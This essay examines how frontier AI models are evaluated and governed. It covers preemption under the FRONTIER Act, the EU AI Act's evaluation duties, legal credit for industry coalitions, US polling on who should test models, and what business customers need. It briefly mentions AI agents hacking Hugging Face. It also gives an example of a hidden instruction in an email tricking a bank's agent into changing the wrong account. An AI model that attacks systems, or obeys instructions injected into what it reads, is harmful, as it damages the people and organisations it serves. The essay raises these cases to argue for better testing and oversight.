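The FRONTIER Act could override much of this. Its sponsors narrowed its effect on state law after their first draft, but the bill as introduced would still block state rules on transparency, third-party auditing, independent verification and incident reporting. Several safety advocates who otherwise liked the bill pointed out that state laws would lose force before the federal system was running. Until then, a developer might face no audit requirement, and coalitions and voluntary pledges would be the main check left.

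### The European Union requires evaluation

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in making evaluation compulsory. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with enough computing power does. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, attack them to find weaknesses, and document the results. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them.

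The Act lets a developer choose between internal and external testing. Its Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is stricter. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter promise to use qualified, independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. The two main exceptions are when a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, and when a developer searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator.

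The second exception could matter a lot because evaluators are scarce. A coalition could make the exception harder to use by training evaluators or listing qualified ones. A coalition's own staff probably could not serve as the external evaluator, because the developer would help fund and govern the coalition.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act lets developers rely on an approved code to show that they meet their duties. A company that does not sign has to show this some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

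Membership of an industry body has no such value, and the FMF's members are not all signatories of the code. Five of its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) were among the first to sign in August 2025. The sixth, Meta, refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Two companies outside the FMF also signed, Mistral the whole code and xAI only the safety and security chapter. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list. A European regulator who treated FMF membership as a sign of commitment to the code would therefore have wrongly credited Meta and overlooked Mistral and xAI.

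An FMF member can still use the FMF's methods in Europe. If the FMF's report on biological tests describes the best current practice, a developer can cite it to show that an evaluation was up to date. The Commission can disagree, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand the access they need. These powers give Europe something like the government backing that INPO's inspections had in the nuclear industry, although the Commission has far less experience with AI models than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has with reactors.

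### Should membership earn legal credit?

A government could give coalition members legal credit by treating them as complying with a safety law, protecting them in lawsuits, reviewing their models faster or preferring them as suppliers. Any of these would give developers a stronger reason to join than a vague gain in reputation, and would also reduce free-riding.

Reducing members' liability might, however, attract careless developers rather than careful ones. Suppose joining costs $20 million a year and the law halves what members have to pay in lawsuits. A careful developer that expects to pay $30 million would save only $15 million by joining, so it stays out. A careless developer that expects to pay $100 million would save $50 million, so it joins. Its victims then receive half as much, and it has less reason to prevent accidents.

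Giving credit only to developers that pass an outside check, as SB 813 did with certification, would largely solve this problem if the check were strict, because a careless developer would have to become more careful to get the protection. Giving credit for membership alone would be much riskier.

Credit would also give public power to whoever writes the coalition's rules. If the law treats SAFA's standards as sufficient, SAFA's founders can change what the law requires by revising those standards. The Accord could gradually lead to the same result if the six companies agreed on minimum standards through the FMF and Congress later copied them into law, much as the US government copied the American Petroleum Institute's weak standards for offshore drilling.

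US courts have ruled on a similar arrangement in horse racing. In 2020, Congress let a private authority write national rules on doping and track safety, with oversight from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this was unconstitutional because the FTC could not change the rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power, and another appeals court upheld the revised law. A statute that gave SAFA's rules legal force without letting an agency change them would probably face the same challenge.

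The EU keeps more control over private standards. Independent standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, and industry experts do much of the drafting. Following such a standard counts as evidence of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Developers can therefore contribute what they know about testing, but the Commission must also accept the resulting standard.

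American children's privacy law comes closest to giving companies credit for membership itself. The FTC can approve an industry programme whose rules protect children at least as well as the FTC's own, and a website that follows an approved programme counts as complying with the law. The programme has to review its members every year, discipline those that break the rules and report to the FTC. In 2021, the FTC removed the company Aristotle's programme from its approved list after FTC staff raised concerns that Aristotle was not monitoring its members closely enough. An AI coalition could operate on similar terms, but the FMF would first have to start checking its members.

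## What do the public and business customers think?

Most Americans want someone other than the developer to test powerful AI models, and independent experts are the most popular choice. But no known poll from 2025 or 2026 mentions the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) or the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), or covers testing by a body that several developers run together. There is also little public evidence that business customers ask whether a developer belongs to a coalition.

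### Who should test the models?

In a Gallup survey of US adults, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The survey ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*.

These figures add up to 157%, so many people chose more than one tester. At least 9% must have chosen both experts and companies (72% + 37% − 100%), so people who want outside tests don't necessarily object to developers running their own as well.

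Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026, but its public summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), does not report repeating this question. The 72% figure is from more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and opinion may have changed since.

Other pollsters have asked narrower questions. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, on whether testing should be compulsory. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), respondents made a series of choices between two policies, none of which offered independent experts as testers. Verasight measured support for independent review in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) but did not ask people to rank it against other kinds of testing.

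| Poll | Date and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, via Vigers and Lall | 25 April–5 May 2025, US adults | Independent experts, government or each company as testers | 72%, 48% and 37% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, via The Hill | May 2026, Republican voters | Mandatory, voluntary or no testing | 71%, 17% and 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% and 22%, with 14% not sure |
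| AI Policy Institute | Same | Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% and 24%, with 14% not sure |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Support or oppose required independent review before deployment | 89% and 11% |

Verasight's 89% probably overstates how firm people's views are. The answers for and against add up to 100%, so nobody was recorded as unsure. In the same survey, Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, and let them answer that they didn't know enough. 56% gave that answer, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

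Voters' answers also depend on the alternative they are offered. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would ban it if the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. A majority supported federal oversight under all eight wordings of the question, though its size varied from 59% to 78%.

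### Trust in companies, trust in government and support for rules

Polls on trust in AI companies suggest how people might react to a testing body that the companies control. They can't replace polls on who should test AI models, because someone who distrusts the companies can still think they should test their own models, which they know best.

Trust in AI companies is low. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* adds that many lacked confidence that the companies could regulate themselves, and that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. In a Quinnipiac University poll published around 1 October, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

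Verasight's most relevant question for SAFA is probably the one about the motives behind regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of the respondents, 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15% saw both motives equally. A third didn't have enough information. SAFA's founders would face that suspicion from the start, although many people have yet to form a view.

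Americans don't trust the government much either. For *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed US adults from 17 to 23 February and asked separately how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Democrats had become more sceptical of the government than Republicans. CBS News also found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately.

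In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

The public trusts businesses in general slightly more than the government. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2025* (2025), 43% trusted businesses to act in society's best interest and 31% trusted the federal government to do so. But only 31% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had since become more sceptical of how businesses use it. These questions cover every company that uses AI, so they are weak evidence about trust in the few that build frontier models.

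Support for rules is much clearer. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026)). A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

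Navigator Research reports that Americans most trust independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. This matches Gallup's result on testing, and distrust of both companies and politicians may explain much of it. But none of these pollsters asked whether people would still prefer the experts if AI companies paid them, as coalition members probably would.

### What this implies for a coalition

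Of the options offered in these polls, one in Gallup's 2025 survey comes closest to describing a coalition. In that survey, 53% said companies should work together to create a shared set of rules, almost as many as the 54% who wanted the government to make the rules. Only 16% thought each company should make its own. Many Americans therefore seem to distinguish an industry standard from a company's private policy, which is encouraging for the FMF and SAFA.

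Differences between the questions may explain the apparent conflict with the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which 24% chose company-led standards. People in the Gallup survey could support both government and industry rules, and at least 7% did, whereas the AI Policy Institute made them choose one. The AI Policy Institute also told people that under the company-led option, companies would judge whether they were meeting their own standards, while Gallup's option covered only who writes the rules. Perhaps people will accept rules written by the industry as long as somebody else checks compliance, but no pollster has tested that directly.

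*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by the research organisation RAND that gives some support to shared arrangements for managing AI. The survey asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who picked another option chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Hassabis's original plan, with its federal oversight, looks like a public-private partnership, unlike SAFA as reported in September.

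People who cared more about monitoring AI were also less attracted to private firms. For each extra point in a person's rating of the importance of monitoring, the odds of choosing private firms rather than "none of the above" fell by about 9%, while the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23%. The question was about running AI systems, not testing them, so the answers are little evidence of who should carry out an evaluation.

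In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, reported that Americans ranked technology companies fourth among those who should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. This ranking is consistent with Gallup's.

None of this shows whether people would trust SAFA to test a model. Many people might treat it like a company testing itself if a pollster said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set it up, but think of independent experts if the description emphasised its scientists. A better survey would describe SAFA to half the sample as funded and governed by AI companies, and to the other half as funded by them but governed by outside experts. The difference between the answers would show how much an independent board matters to the public.

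Opinion outside the United States may differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. An industry body might therefore find it harder to compete with the government for public trust in Singapore than in the United States.

### Critics and defenders of self-regulation

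Some prominent critics have worked in the industry. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in late September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. She also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics, after his remarks at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam.

Academics gave more detailed reasons when the White House Accord came out a few days later. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" in the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected their effects to get worse as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks,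 because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions.

Pascal's objection is harder for a coalition to answer than Jia's. Better tests might prevent some hacking incidents, but they would not make developers pay for the rest.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university as Jia, was more positive. He thought the Accord balanced regulation with freedom to innovate, and noted that innovation includes work on making models safer. President Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

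Defenders of industry bodies also argue that developers know more than legislators and can act sooner. Their knowledge is a fairly strong reason to have developers design the tests, since a legislature can't write a good virology exam, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether their own models passed.

The evidence is mixed on whether industry bodies act faster than governments. Congress had not agreed on a law by October 2026, and lawmakers were likely to be away until after the November elections, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. An industry body can also replace an outdated test without waiting for a vote. But governments can act quickly when they already have the power to do so. The Commerce Department shut down Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, while the FMF was three years old when it published its jailbreak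 scale for comment.

Some opponents of regulation say it would help China overtake the United States. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September, 73% thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% thought the opposite. Still, 69% in the Quinnipiac poll said it was important to keep competing with China. Daniel Kokotajlo told Reuters that this was an "important concern" but not top of mind for most Americans, "nor should it be".

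### What business customers ask for

No large buyer is publicly known to require a developer to belong to the FMF or any other evaluation coalition. But business customers have organised to influence how others measure and regulate AI.

Several business customers joined the US government's AI consortium when it began in February 2024. Shepardson's *US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks* named JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America among the first members, and CDO Magazine's *US Government Announces AI Safety Institute Consortium of 200+ Members* (2024) also listed Pfizer, Mastercard and Wells Fargo. More recently, NIST has listed Boeing and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks. These companies presumably want a say in how testing methods develop. Joining does not give them test results for the models they buy.

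JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard are also on a committee that Partnership on AI is forming to develop best practices for companies that use AI. Partnership on AI is a non-profit with members from business and civil society. Its *Enterprise AI* says the non-profit held two workshops with more than 20 organisations to find out what guidance these companies needed. That suggests many are still working out how to adopt AI responsibly, which comes before deciding what evidence to demand from a supplier.

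Other groups of customers mainly want to influence the law. In June 2025, eight companies, including Salesforce, Atlassian and Docusign, launched the AI Integrators Council for firms that build AI into their own products. Its executive director, Wes McClelland, told Axios (2025) that policy proposals too often lacked a "nuanced view of the AI ecosystem". A company that only adds a model to its software might be unable to follow a rule written for the model's developer, since it can't see how the developer trained the model.

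Seven large companies formed America's AI Deployer Council in November 2026. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system, often one that somebody else built. The council's founders may have had much the same motive as the founders of the AI Integrators Council, who wanted to give companies like theirs their own voice in policy. If so, the Deployer Council is evidence that large customers don't want to leave the rules to developers, but not that they want developers to join a coalition.

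Business customers also have good reason to prefer test results to membership. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to read customers' emails and update their accounts. The bank needs to know how often a hidden instruction in an email could trick the agent into changing the wrong account. FMF membership belongs to the developer, so it can't help the bank choose between two models from the same company. A test of whether the model could help make a biological weapon is important to the public but would be little use to the bank. Even a relevant result might not apply if the bank connected the model to its own software in a way the testers never tried.

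A coalition that wanted business customers to care about its work could publish results for each version of a model, including tests of everyday risks. But if customers became its main audience, it might neglect dangers that fall mostly on other people.

Insurers need similar evidence. The AI Underwriting Company's support for AVERI suggests that at least one company in this market sees value in outside checks. An insurer that knew how often a model failed could charge customers more for using one that failed often. The FMF publishes nothing that would help insurers set those prices, and no insurer is publicly known to offer a discount to customers who use its members' models. Investors don't seem to insist on membership either, as xAI's fundraising showed.
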